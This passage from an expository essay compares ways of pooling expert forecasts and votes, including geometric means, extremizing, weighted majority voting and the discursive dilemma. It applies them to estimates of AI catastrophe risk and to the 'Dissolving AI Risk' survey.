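To see why this can be right, suppose that two forecasters start at 50% for some event and that there are three independent pieces of evidence, each of which doubles the odds. Both forecasters know the first piece, one also knows the second, and the other also knows the third. Each therefore doubles their odds twice, from 1 to 4, and says 80%. All three pieces together would give odds of 8, or 89%. Geometric pooling gives 80%, which is too low, and multiplicative pooling gives 94%, which is too high because it counts the first piece twice. Raising the geometric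 pool's odds of 4 to the power 1.5 gives exactly 8.

If the forecasters had shared all their evidence, the right power would have been 1, which is ordinary geometric pooling. If they had shared none, it would have been 2, which is multiplicative pooling for two people with a 50% prior. Tammet and colleagues treat all of these as one family of rules that differ only in how heavily they count each person's log odds. For a panel of five, the powers range from 1 to 5.

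They also show how overconfidence can cancel the need to extremize. Suppose two experts have separate evidence that justifies odds of 4 each, but both exaggerate and report 16. The correct combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16, which is also the geometric mean of their reports. Extremizing would make the answer too high.

Researchers have found that extremizing often helps in practice. Satopää and colleagues (2014) cite an experiment by Barbara Mellers and others in which it improved average forecasts of international events. They take such results as support for their view that forecasters disagree mainly because they know different things. If random errors caused the disagreement, there would be no reason for the best combined forecast to lie outside the range of the individual ones.

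In a separate 2014 study, Satopää, Jonathan Baron and four co-authors compared pooling rules on about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions. The extremized geometric mean of the odds had the best Brier score. Even without extremizing, the geometric mean was more accurate than the mean or median probability.

Later work has made it clearer when to extremize. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average forecast of people who work closely together needs little extremizing, while the average of forecasts from very different sources needs a lot. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), the average forecast of a team of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, often needs little or no extremizing because teammates already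 share most of their information. If AI experts share most of their evidence, this is a reason not to extremize their pooled credence much.

Even the direction in which to extremize is unclear. Extremizing away from 50% makes sense if the experts started there. If they started at 1%, their evidence raised the panel's figure to 4.4%, and extremizing away from 1% would raise it further. With the same power of 1.5, the result would be 8.9% instead of 1.0%.

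### Should the geometric mean of the odds be the default?

Some forecasters recommend combining probabilities with the geometric mean of the odds unless there is a particular reason to use another method. They mainly cite its accuracy in tests like the 2014 study, but also that it is externally Bayesian and makes better use of extreme forecasts. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10% and a well-informed insider gives it 0.1%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.0%, or 0.3% if the insider instead says 0.01%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is about 5% in both cases, so the insider's greater confidence barely changes it.

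These forecasters make exceptions. If each probability comes from a different theory and exactly one theory is true, they use the mean. If some forecasters are badly calibrated and give extreme answers, they leave those people out or use the median. On this view, whether to report 17.2% or 4.4% for the panel depends partly on how the experts reached their answers. The mean is appropriate if an expert says 60% because their favourite theory implies it, and the geometric mean if they have already allowed for the chance that the theory is wrong. Researchers can't distinguish these two kinds of answer if they ask only for a number.

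*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean as the default instead. One of its objections is that the insider example is circular because it relies on extreme probabilities being a sign of strong evidence, which they aren't always. Suppose one expert thinks a coin is fair, and so gives any particular sequence of 20 tosses a probability of about one in a million. A second expert gives one sequence a probability of 10%. The second expert must know something unusual about the coin, even though the first gave the more extreme probability. Similarly, the panel member at 0.1% may have found a strong argument that AI is safe, or may give a low probability to any disaster that has never happened.

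The post also objects that one unreliable person can distort an average of log odds more than an average of probabilities. A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, so in a large group nobody can move the mean very far, but log odds have no limits. A commenter replied with an example in which the mean does worse. Nine people estimate the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain. The geometric mean of the odds is about one in 20 million.

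The post's defenders can give an example with the same numbers in which the arithmetic mean does better. Nine people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. They consider only the sequence's length and say one in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up, found that it occurs in every variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says one in ten. The tenth person is right, but their estimate barely affects the geometric mean. No formula that uses only the ten numbers can give a good answer in both cases.

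Another of the post's objections is that the results may not add up. Three experts consider three possibilities, exactly one of which is true. Each gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. Taking the geometric mean of the odds separately for each possibility gives 32.5% three times, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the answer to one question depends on whether anyone asked about the others. This is the same weakness that would let a chairman lower a panel's figure by splitting catastrophe into separate causes. (The post also argues that probabilities are the right scale for decisions, which is a question about policy as much as about accuracy.)

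Theoretical objections would matter less if the geometric mean were reliably more accurate. Another commenter on the post says that it does better on single yes/no questions in data from the forecasting website Metaculus. In one comparison of about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily than old ones, the geometric mean of the odds had a Brier score of 0.116 and the mean had 0.122 (lower is better). Without that weighting, the scores were 0.130 and 0.138. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily therefore improved the scores about twice as much as using the geometric mean instead of the mean.

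Part of the advantage may also come from forecasters' underconfidence. On most questions the geometric mean of the odds is further from 50% than the mean of the probabilities, so if forecasters as a group are too cautious, it will tend to score better whether or not it combines their information well. Metaculus users were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so soon afterwards. Such changes are also a problem for extremizing, because someone looking back at old forecasts can nearly always find a power that would have improved them, but that power may be wrong for the next set of questions.

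The most recent test, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable. It combined forecasts from pairs of AI models on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about real events, and measured how often two weaker models together matched the best single model in their group. The simple mean did so for 6.2% of 1,121 pairs and the geometric mean of the odds for 4.6%. With weights learned for each model from past questions, weighted sums of the probabilities succeeded for 28% of pairs and weighted sums of the log odds for only 7%. The learned weights didn't have to add up to one, so summing the probabilities could also lower every forecast if the models' forecasts tended to be too high, and some of its advantage may come from that.

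### Do these results apply to AI catastrophe?

These tests are weak evidence about which rule to use for AI catastrophe, partly because the rules often nearly agree on ordinary questions. For the 30% and 80% in Tammet and colleagues' Cambridge example, the mean is 55%, the geometric result is 57%, and multiplicative pooling with a 50% prior gives 63%. But on the five-expert panel, the mean is four times the geometric result, because the credences are small and far apart.

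The Brier score, which most of these tests use, is also not very sensitive to errors about small probabilities. Suppose the panel raised its pooled odds to the power 2.5, which would lower its probability from 4.4% to 0.045%. If a catastrophe then happened, the panel's Brier score would be only slightly worse, 1.00 instead of 0.91, even though it had given the event about a hundredth of the original probability. The *logarithmic score*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, would worsen from 3.1 to 7.7. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score but made the logarithmic score clearly worse. A method can therefore do well in Brier-scored tournaments and still be dangerously overconfident about rare disasters.

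The tests also depend on hundreds of resolved questions, from which researchers can learn whether a group of forecasters is underconfident and whose forecasts deserve more weight. No question about AI catastrophe has resolved yet. The reasoning about shared evidence still applies, because it doesn't depend on a track record. It favours 4.4% over the multiplicative results if the experts have mostly read the same arguments. But it can't show that 4.4% is more accurate than 17.2%, because that depends on whether the experts are interpreting the same evidence differently or answering from rival theories, only one of which is true.

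## What a vote keeps and loses of a credence

Every pooling rule so far needs a probability from each expert. A vote needs only a yes or a no, but if everyone votes by the same standard, we can work out the result from their probabilities.

### Comparing the median with a threshold

Suppose an odd number of people vote on whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is at least some threshold, and each votes yes if their own credence is at or above it. Put them in order from the lowest credence to the highest. If the person in the middle is at or above the threshold, so is everyone higher up, and together they form a majority for yes. If the person in the middle is below it, so is everyone lower down, and the majority votes no. The majority therefore votes yes exactly when the median credence reaches the threshold. (An even number of people can tie. Without the expert at 0.1%, the five-expert panel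 would split two against two on a threshold of 10%.)

The table shows how the panel would vote at four thresholds, and whether two of its pooled probabilities reach them.

| Threshold | Vote | Does the mean (17.2%) reach it? | Does the geometric pool (4.4%) reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Yes, 4 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | Yes, 3 to 2 | Yes | No |
| 10% | No, 3 to 2 | Yes | No |
| 50% | No, 4 to 1 | No | No |

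At a threshold of 10%, three of the five experts vote that the risk is lower, but the mean of their credences is 17.2%. The vote and the mean give different results at any threshold above 5% and up to 17.2%. This happens because the panel's opinions are skewed, with most of them low and one very high. If opinions were spread symmetrically, the mean would equal the median and would always give the same result as the vote. The AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a 10% threshold would produce the same disagreement.

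A vote records which side of the threshold each person is on, but not how far they are from it. If the expert at 60% moved to 99%, the mean would rise to 25%, but no vote in the table would change. If the middle expert moved from 5% to 4.9%, the mean would fall by only 0.02 percentage points, but the 5% vote would change from 3–2 in favour to 3–2 against.

Voting at several thresholds recovers some of what a single vote loses. Four experts vote yes at 1% and three at 5%, so exactly one has a credence of at least 1% but less than 5%. With enough thresholds, we could work out the whole list of credences. We can do part of this for the national-security survey, where 87% of respondents would vote yes at 10%, about three quarters at 15%, half at 33% and a quarter at 75%.

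We could get the panel's mean credence from votes if the panel voted at every threshold from 0 to 100%. Someone with a credence of 20% would vote yes at the lowest 20% of thresholds and no at the rest, so the average share of yes votes would equal the panel's mean credence, 17.2%. A single vote uses only one of those thresholds, which is a drawback if a pollster picked it arbitrarily but an advantage if a decision depends on it, for instance because a precaution is worth taking only if the risk is at least 1%.

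### When voters choose their own thresholds

Most ballots don't state a threshold. When scientists vote on whether a drug is safe enough to approve, each must estimate the risk and decide how much risk is acceptable. Boyer-Kassem (2016), in *Scientific expertise, risk assessment, and majority voting*, models disagreements on such committees as differences in the members' estimates, in how much risk they accept, or in both.

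The tally doesn't show whether people disagree about the size of the risk or about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose five people vote by three to two that AI is too dangerous. They might be the five-expert panel, all with a limit of 5%. They might instead all put the risk at 5%, with three accepting at most 1% and two accepting up to 10%. The people voting yes might even be those who think the risk is lower. Three people at 1% with a limit of 0.5% would outvote two people at 20% with a limit of 25%. The mean credences of these three groups are 17.2%, 5% and 8.6%. Depending on its members' limits, the five-expert panel could produce any result from a unanimous yes to a unanimous no.

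Private limits can also produce a verdict that conflicts with the group's median estimate and median limit. Suppose three experts put the risk at 2%, 6% and 10%, and their limits are 3%, 1% and 12% respectively. The median estimate, 6%, is twice the median limit, 3%. But only the expert at 6% thinks the risk is too high, so the group votes two to one that it is acceptable. The vote depends on the median of the *differences* between each person's estimate and limit, which can't be calculated from the two medians.

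Boyer-Kassem's 2016 paper defended majority voting in these cases as robust, but *Scientific Expertise and Risk Aggregation* (2022) argues that it has significant drawbacks. Majority voting is nevertheless common. Boyer-Kassem's *Beyond Numbers* lists the US Food and Drug Administration and several European agencies among the bodies whose expert committees use it. A committee on AI risk could avoid the ambiguity by stating the threshold in the question, or by asking separately about the risk and the limit, as the national-security survey did.

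### Weighting votes by reliability

A group can get more out of its votes by counting some of them more heavily. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely to be correct beforehand, that the voters are independent, and that we know how often each voter is right. Someone who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to vote yes when yes is correct as when no is correct, so their vote multiplies the odds of the answer they choose by nine. To combine the votes, we start from even odds, multiply by this factor for each yes voter and divide by it for each no voter. If we take logarithms, this becomes a weighted vote in which each person's weight is

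w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the person is right. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, credit Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and Shapley and Grofman (1984) with proving that these weights are optimal.

The optimal weights solve the earlier problem, in which two people who are each right 55% of the time can outvote an expert who is right 90% of the time. The expert gets a weight of 2.2 and the others get 0.2 each, so the expert always decides and the group is right 90% of the time, up from 75% with simple majority voting. Simple majority voting would match the expert's accuracy if the other two were each right 75% of the time, because their weights would then add up to the expert's 2.2.

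Weaker voters can still make a group more accurate when their votes count for less. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, considers a group with two voters who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than one of the better voters alone. If the votes are weighted so that the weaker voters decide only when the two better ones disagree, the group is right 92.7% of the time.

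These weights are the same log odds that multiplicative pooling adds. Suppose the five experts vote on whether a catastrophe is more likely than not, and each expert's credence accurately measures how likely their vote is to be right. The four no votes have weights of 6.9, 4.6, 2.9 and 1.4, and the one yes vote has a weight of 0.4. The no votes outweigh the yes vote by 15.4, which puts the odds of a catastrophe at about 2 in 10 million, the same figure that multiplicative pooling gave with a prior of 50%.

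Nobody can calculate such weights for AI catastrophe. Romaniega Sancho calls measuring voters' real competence "impractical (or even impossible)" in general, and here there are no past catastrophes to test anyone's judgment against. The formula also assumes that a voter is equally reliable whichever answer is correct. If 5% of predicted disasters happen, someone who votes no on every prediction is right 95% of the time, and the formula gives them a weight of 2.9. But their vote gives no information about whether a particular disaster will happen, so its weight should be zero. The formula also requires voters to be independent, and experts who have read the same arguments about AI are not.

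### Votes and averages on questions with known answers

A group with no track record for its members could use each member's stated confidence in place of their reliability. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Group Decisions Based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting* with 21 students in seven groups of three. Each student watched a rapid sequence of 11 to 13 red and blue disks and judged whether it came from a fair coin or from one that gave red 60% of the time. The students in a group saw different sequences from the same coin, so their evidence was independent. Each student gave an answer and a confidence, then the group discussed the question and gave a joint answer.

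Each group did this 12 times, for a total of 84 decisions. In 66.7% of them, the majority of the students' first answers matched the answer the evidence best supported. When the researchers weighted the same answers by the log odds of the stated confidences, the match rate was 76.2%, the same as for the groups' own decisions after discussion. The gap is probably larger than it would be elsewhere, because the researchers designed half of the trials so that one confident student ought to outweigh two doubtful ones. The students were also judging a kind of sequence for which earlier research had found people's confidence to be accurate, and there is no such research on confidence about AI catastrophe.

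Confidence doesn't help when most people are confidently wrong. Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania because it is the state's best-known city. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg often also know that others will get it wrong. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, use this knowledge by asking people to predict how others will vote. One method they test chooses the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets a larger share of the votes than people predicted on average.

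To see why this can work, suppose that some widely available evidence leads 80% of people to vote yes if the answer is yes and 70% to vote yes if the answer is no, so the majority votes yes either way. If people know these two percentages but are unsure which applies, they will predict a yes vote of about 75% on average. When the answer is no, only 70% vote yes, which is less than they predicted, so the surprisingly popular answer is no, which is correct.

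McCoy and Prelec compared several methods on 490 questions from seven studies. Participants judged whether each US state's largest city was its capital, whether works of art cost more than $30,000, whether skin lesions were malignant and whether general-knowledge statements were true. A statistical model based on the same idea made 27% fewer errors than majority voting, and choosing the surprisingly popular answer was about as accurate.

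For 210 of the questions, participants also said how confident they were. On those questions, the model made 30% fewer errors than majority voting and 20% fewer than the mean of the participants' probabilities, which implies that averaging made only about 12% fewer errors than voting. Geometric pooling gave much the same answers as the mean. Asking participants about one another therefore helped more than asking them for probabilities instead of votes.

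A survey on AI catastrophe could easily ask respondents to predict each other's answers. This might help if, for example, a minority had seen worrying test results inside AI companies and knew that most respondents hadn't. But it could also mislead if respondents underestimate how worried their colleagues are, because "yes" would then be surprisingly popular whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Also, some participants knew the answers to the questions about state capitals, whereas nobody knows whether an AI catastrophe will happen this century.

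### What discussion does to a majority

In these studies, people answered before hearing anyone else's answer. In *The Crowd Classification Problem*, Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) studied what happens when people can change their votes after seeing how others voted. They ran 60 trials, each with 20 people and one factual question, such as whether more or less than 60% of Americans think science and technology improve our lives.

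The majority was right at the start in 33 trials, and the share of correct votes then rose in 27 of them and fell in none. The majority was wrong at the start in 26 trials, and the share of correct votes fell in 17 of them and rose in only 4. The remaining trial began with a tie. In one trial, a wrong majority of 53% grew to 74%. People in the minority are more likely to switch, so the majority tends to grow whether it is right or wrong, and a group that began almost evenly split can end up looking as if it mostly agreed.

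Sharing numbers before the vote doesn't necessarily prevent this. Becker and colleagues imagine a team that can buy software for $100,000 or build it for less, but doesn't know that building is cheaper. During discussion, the mean estimate of the building cost falls from $132,500 to $120,000, which is closer to the truth. But the share voting to buy rises from 60% to 80%, because some members who started below $100,000 move towards the mean and end up above $100,000.

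They prove that if discussion leads to a consensus, the original majority grows unless the threshold is between the original median and the consensus. On the five-expert panel, the median is 5% and, if all five experts are equally influential, the consensus will be the mean, 17.2%. Suppose each expert moves halfway there. Their credences become 8.7%, 9.1%, 11.1%, 18.6% and 38.6%. At a 50% threshold, a vote of four to one against becomes unanimous. At 10%, a vote of three to two against becomes three to two in favour, although the mean is still 17.2%.

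Becker and colleagues advise groups that want accuracy not to vote. If a group has to vote, they advise keeping its members independent. This advice seems too strong for experts, who can exchange reasons and evidence, whereas the people in the 60 trials saw only each other's votes. And because more of the groups started out right than wrong, the average share of correct votes rose by about two percentage points. Becker and colleagues also cite simulations in which majority voting among independent people does about as well as averaging their estimates, and theoretical work in which it sometimes does better. Voting before and after a discussion would at least show whether the discussion had simply enlarged the original majority.

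### Letting people abstain

A yes/no ballot gives a guess the same weight as a considered judgment. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, proves a jury theorem for voters who may abstain. Before the final vote, each voter answers a series of similar questions and learns after each one whether they were right. This teaches them how accurate they are, but doesn't make them more accurate. They then vote only if they are confident enough that they are right more than half the time.

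As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is correct approaches 1 if the voters' average reliability stays above one half by some fixed margin and every competent voter has at least some minimum chance of voting. The theorem still requires the voters to judge independently.

Karge also simulated groups in which half of the voters are right 35% of the time and the other half 75% of the time, so their average reliability is 55%. Each voter practises on 19 questions and then votes only if they think it more likely than not that they beat chance, which in effect means getting at least ten right. The weaker voters manage this about 9% of the time and the stronger ones about 99%, so those who vote are right about 72% of the time on average. These groups did better than groups in which everyone voted, even when the voters started with the wrong idea of their own ability. But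 when Karge required voters to be much more confident before voting, many of the stronger ones abstained too, and the results got worse.

This depends mostly on the practice questions, and no comparable questions exist for AI catastrophe. If experts had to judge their own competence to vote, the cautious ones might abstain and leave the decision to the overconfident ones.

### The case for voting anyway

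A vote is hard to influence by exaggerating. If the five-expert panel reports its mean, the expert at 20% can make the group's figure exactly 20% by claiming a credence of 33.9%, or the expert at 60% could instead raise it to 25.2% by claiming to be certain. Neither claim would change the median. An expert above the median can change it only by giving a number below the median, which moves the result further from what that expert believes. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) uses medians to build rules with similar protection for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

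This matters because, as Boyer-Kassem points out, some experts have conflicts of interest and others simply want their own view to prevail. Both could apply to people who work for AI companies or campaign against them. Voting doesn't stop experts from lying about which side of a threshold they are on, but it limits each of them to one vote. If the panel member at 5% wanted more precautions and voted that the risk was at least 10%, the panel's verdict at that threshold would change.

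Votes also limit the damage from careless answers. If the expert who answered 0.1% had typed 0.0000001% instead, the panel's geometric pool would fall from 4.4% to 0.3%, but all four votes in the table would stay the same.

Another advantage is that people can often vote honestly without having a precise credence. Someone who thinks the risk is between 2% and 30% can say that it is at least 1% and below 50%. They have difficulty only with a threshold inside their range, such as 10%. If a survey makes them type a single number, they have to invent one, and averaging gives it the same weight as a number that someone spent weeks working out.

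Boyer-Kassem would go further and have experts grade each hypothesis in words, such as "likely" or "very unlikely", and report the median grade. One reason is that votes can be misleading when experts choose between several hypotheses. Suppose Alice grades hypothesis B good and A fair, Bob grades B fair and A poor, and Carmen grades A excellent and B poor. B wins by two votes to one. But A's grades are excellent, fair and poor, while B's are good, fair and poor, so A has the better set.

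Boyer-Kassem argues that grades can differ from votes even when the choice is between a claim and its denial, because someone unsure might grade both as good hypotheses that deserve more research. This can't happen if the grades describe probabilities, since nobody can consistently think that a catastrophe is likely and that its absence is also likely. For AI catastrophe, grades of probability would mainly be useful for showing how likely the group thinks one is, provided everyone uses the words in the same way. The simplest way to ensure this is to define each grade as a range of probabilities, and then grading amounts to voting at several thresholds at once.

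Such votes show the median much more precisely than the mean. If we knew only how the five experts had voted at 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, we could tell that their median was at least 5% and below 10%, but their mean could be anywhere from 13.2% to about 33%.

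## When the steps of an argument are judged separately

Many arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe have several steps, all of which must be true. For example, one argument is that someone will build very advanced AI, the AI will be *misaligned* (it will pursue goals its builders didn't intend), and the safeguards against it will fail. A panel can judge the whole argument at once, or judge each step and work out what follows. The two methods can give different answers even if every panel member reasons perfectly.

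### A majority for each step and against the conclusion

Suppose three experts take for granted that someone will build advanced AI. They agree that there will be a catastrophe if and only if the AI is misaligned and the safeguards fail.

| | Will the AI be misaligned? | Will the safeguards fail? | Will there be a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
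| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both steps but rejects the conclusion that follows from them, although no individual expert is inconsistent. Legal scholars first described this problem, the *discursive dilemma*, in courts with several judges. The judges may find by majority that there was a valid contract and that the defendant's conduct breached it, but also by majority that the defendant isn't liable. The conflict can be starker with more steps. If there are three steps and each of three experts doubts a different one, each step still has a two-to-one majority, but no expert expects a catastrophe.

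List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that other voting methods can't avoid the problem either. According to their theorem, no procedure for combining yes/no judgments on two steps and their conclusion can do all of the following:

- work for every combination of opinions the members might have, as long as each member's own opinions are logical;
- treat all members equally;
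- treat all propositions alike, so that two propositions with the same supporters get the same answer from the group;
- always give the group opinions that cover every proposition, don't contradict each other and include whatever follows from them.

The example of the three experts shows why. Two of them accept that the AI will be misaligned, two accept that the safeguards will fail, and two accept that there won't be a catastrophe. A procedure that treats people and propositions alike must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is inconsistent. Rejecting all three means holding that the AI won't be misaligned, that the safeguards won't fail, and that there will be a catastrophe anyway.

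A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. It could let one person decide, or it could accept a claim only if a large enough supermajority does. For an argument with two steps and a conclusion, the supermajority has to be more than two thirds, and the three experts would then have no collective opinion on either step or the conclusion.

The dilemma also can't arise if we can line the experts up so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it stands to one side of everyone who rejects it. If the number of experts is odd, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose opinions are consistent. Disagreement about AI may be roughly like this, with some people more worried than others at every step.

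The theorem assumes that each member's answers are consistent with one another, but yes/no answers based on credences often aren't. Someone who is 85% sure of each of six steps, given the ones before, would say yes to every step. Their credence in the conclusion is only 0.85⁶, or 38%, so they would say no to it. *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (Ivanovska and Slavkovik, 2019) studies methods that combine probabilities first and then turn the result into yes/no answers by applying a threshold to each issue. The inconsistency can remain after pooling, because a panel with pooled credences of 85% in each step and a threshold of 50% would also accept every step and reject the conclusion.

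### Which vote is more likely to be right?

Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, compare the two kinds of vote under Condorcet's assumptions that each voter is equally likely to be right about each step and that all these judgments are independent.

Suppose that 101 voters each judge each of two steps correctly 60% of the time, and that both steps are true. The majority judges each step correctly about 98% of the time, so a panel that votes on the steps predicts the catastrophe about 96% of the time. But each voter accepts both steps only 36% of the time, so a panel that votes on the conclusion predicts the catastrophe only about 0.2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. The same thing happens whenever voters judge each step correctly more than 50% but less than about 71% of the time, because most of them then make at least one mistake.

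Voting on the conclusion can be more accurate when there are few voters, they aren't very reliable and the conclusion is rarely true. With three voters who are right 60% of the time, and two steps that each have a 10% chance of being true, a vote on the conclusion is right about 91% of the time and a vote on the steps about 85%. For AI catastrophe, this is a poor reason to prefer voting on the conclusion, because the higher accuracy comes only from reaching "no" more often. Someone who always said no would be right 99% of the time. When a catastrophe is coming, a vote on the conclusion correctly predicts it 30% of the time and a vote on the steps 42%.

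Bovens and Rabinowicz also show that a vote on the steps is more likely to be right for the right reasons than a vote on the conclusion. If a majority of the voters are right about both steps, then a majority must be right about each step, but the reverse isn't true. Voting on the steps also records the group's reasons, so outsiders can challenge them. That would partly answer the complaint that forecasters of AI catastrophe don't explain their numbers.

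### Two experts at 9% and a panel at 25%

Averaging probabilities can produce a similar conflict. Suppose one expert gives a 90% probability to misalignment and 10% to the safeguards failing, and another gives 10% to the first and 90% to the second. Both think the two steps are independent, so both put the probability of catastrophe at 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. The average probability for each step is 50%, and multiplying these averages gives 25%, nearly three times what either expert believes.

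To see where the difference comes from, we can pool the experts' probabilities for all four possible outcomes.

| | First expert | Second expert | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps (catastrophe) | 9% | 9% | 9% | 25% |
| Misalignment only | 81% | 1% | 41% | 25% |
| Safeguard failure only | 1% | 81% | 41% | 25% |
| Neither | 9% | 9% | 9% | 25% |

The linear pool is coherent, but it makes the two steps dependent, as it did the coin and the rain for Bill and Sue. If the AI turns out to be misaligned, the pooled probability that the safeguards fail drops from 50% to 18%.

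This link between the steps makes sense if exactly one of the experts has the right theory and you don't know which. Misaligned AI would then be evidence that the first expert is right, and that expert expects the safeguards to hold. The link makes less sense if each expert could be right about one step and wrong about the other. Geometric pooling keeps the steps independent in this example, but it puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% when both experts put it at 9%.

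A pooling rule can be required to treat events as independent whenever all the experts do. This requirement is very demanding. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) starts with a version that covers any two events, however complicated, and then defines progressively weaker versions to look for one that a reasonable rule could meet.

Averaging the steps can also make the answer too low. If one expert gives 90% to both steps and the other gives 10% to both, their probabilities of catastrophe are 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. Multiplying the mean credences in the steps still gives 25%. In general, for two steps,

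mean of the products = product of the means + covariance,

where the covariance is positive if the experts who give one step a high probability tend to give the other a high probability too. It is −16 percentage points for the first pair of experts and +16 for the second.

The five-expert panel would be like the second pair if its members differed mainly in how worried they were overall. Suppose each member's credence in a catastrophe is the product of the probabilities they give to two equally likely steps. The expert at 1% then gives 10% to each step, and the expert at 60% gives about 77%. Averaging each step across the panel and multiplying the averages gives 9.9%, compared with the panel's mean of 17.2%. With six equally likely steps, the result is 5.4%. The members' opinions about catastrophe are the same in each case, so whoever writes the questionnaire could lower the panel's figure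 by dividing the argument into more steps.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

A 2022 survey produced a similar result with real answers. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay first posted under the name Froolow, Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. The questions followed a chain of steps from a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, and respondents answered on the assumption that someone had invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

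| Step, given the ones before | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
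| **All six multiplied** | **18.7%** |

The averages are geometric means of the odds. When Bates asked the same people directly for the probability of the whole chain, the average was 23.2%, fairly close to the product.

Bates argued that the product was misleading because it ignored how widely people disagreed about each step, and instead built 5,000 synthetic forecasts. Each forecast multiplied six answers, one for each step, with the respondent chosen at random separately for each step. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this technique to argue that we shouldn't be surprised to see no aliens.

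The simple mean of the synthetic forecasts was about 9.6%, and the geometric mean of their odds was about 1.6%, which became the essay's headline figure. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Low results are common because a single low answer can produce one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer can't raise that product, even if it is 100%.

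The main objection was that people's answers to different steps are correlated. One reader imagined an optimist who gives each of the six steps a 10% probability and a pessimist who gives each 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives probabilities of catastrophe of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random would lower the average to 2.6%, because most of the synthetic forecasts would contain several of the optimist's answers. But if the optimist turned out to be wrong about the first step, we would have reason to trust the pessimist more about the rest.

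Bates called this the strongest argument against the method but replied that the correlations in the survey were modest and mostly involved the step about how hard alignment is. Another reader suggested multiplying each respondent's own six answers to see how much the results changed.

| | Simple mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed at random | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

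Bates concluded that the mixing might be lowering the result by about half, and that this was tolerable when people's estimates differed by orders of magnitude. That is reasonable if the aim is only to find the right order of magnitude. But the product of each person's own answers already shows how much people disagree, without any mixing. The mean doesn't require mixing either, because when the answers are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, which Bates later calculated as 9.7%.

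The table also shows that the choice between the two kinds of mean mattered far more than the mixing. Several readers objected that if the synthetic forecasts describe possible worlds, the probability of catastrophe has to be their simple mean. One reader calculated that the essay implied a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35% = 2.7% to the total, so the total can't be 1.6%.

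Bates replied that the geometric mean of the odds was a defensible default for combining forecasts, but that the essay was about the spread of the results. Suppose someone tells you that your house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells you that the chance is 50% if a certain bad electrician wired it and 1% otherwise. It would be worth finding out who did the wiring, because you would sell a house with a 50% risk and do almost nothing about one with a 1% risk.

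This is good advice about houses, where there is a fact about who did the wiring, but it is less clear that the synthetic forecasts correspond to any such fact. One respondent might say 50% because they think alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible, and another because they think its success depends on luck. Their survey answers would be the same, although only the first believes there are safe and dangerous worlds to tell apart. The spread of the forecasts shows how much the respondents disagree, and we can't read it as the chance that we live in a safe world.

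The 1.6% also depended heavily on the lowest answers, rising to about 7% when Bates dropped the lowest tenth of the answers to each step. Long chains tend to give low results whatever their subject. Another reader pointed out that six numbers drawn at random from between 10% and 90% have an average product of 1.6%. Bates answered that people who think there are many separate routes to catastrophe should publish a model that includes them. That is fair, but a survey about one chain can't show that there are no others.

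Links between the parts of a model can also matter. *AI Survival Stories* treats humanity's ways of surviving AI as layers of protection. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that, because of how these layers are related, someone with no information about their reliability should assign doom a higher probability than first appears.

The essay won a third prize of $25,000 in a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, notes that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries.

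### Should a panel judge the steps or the conclusion?

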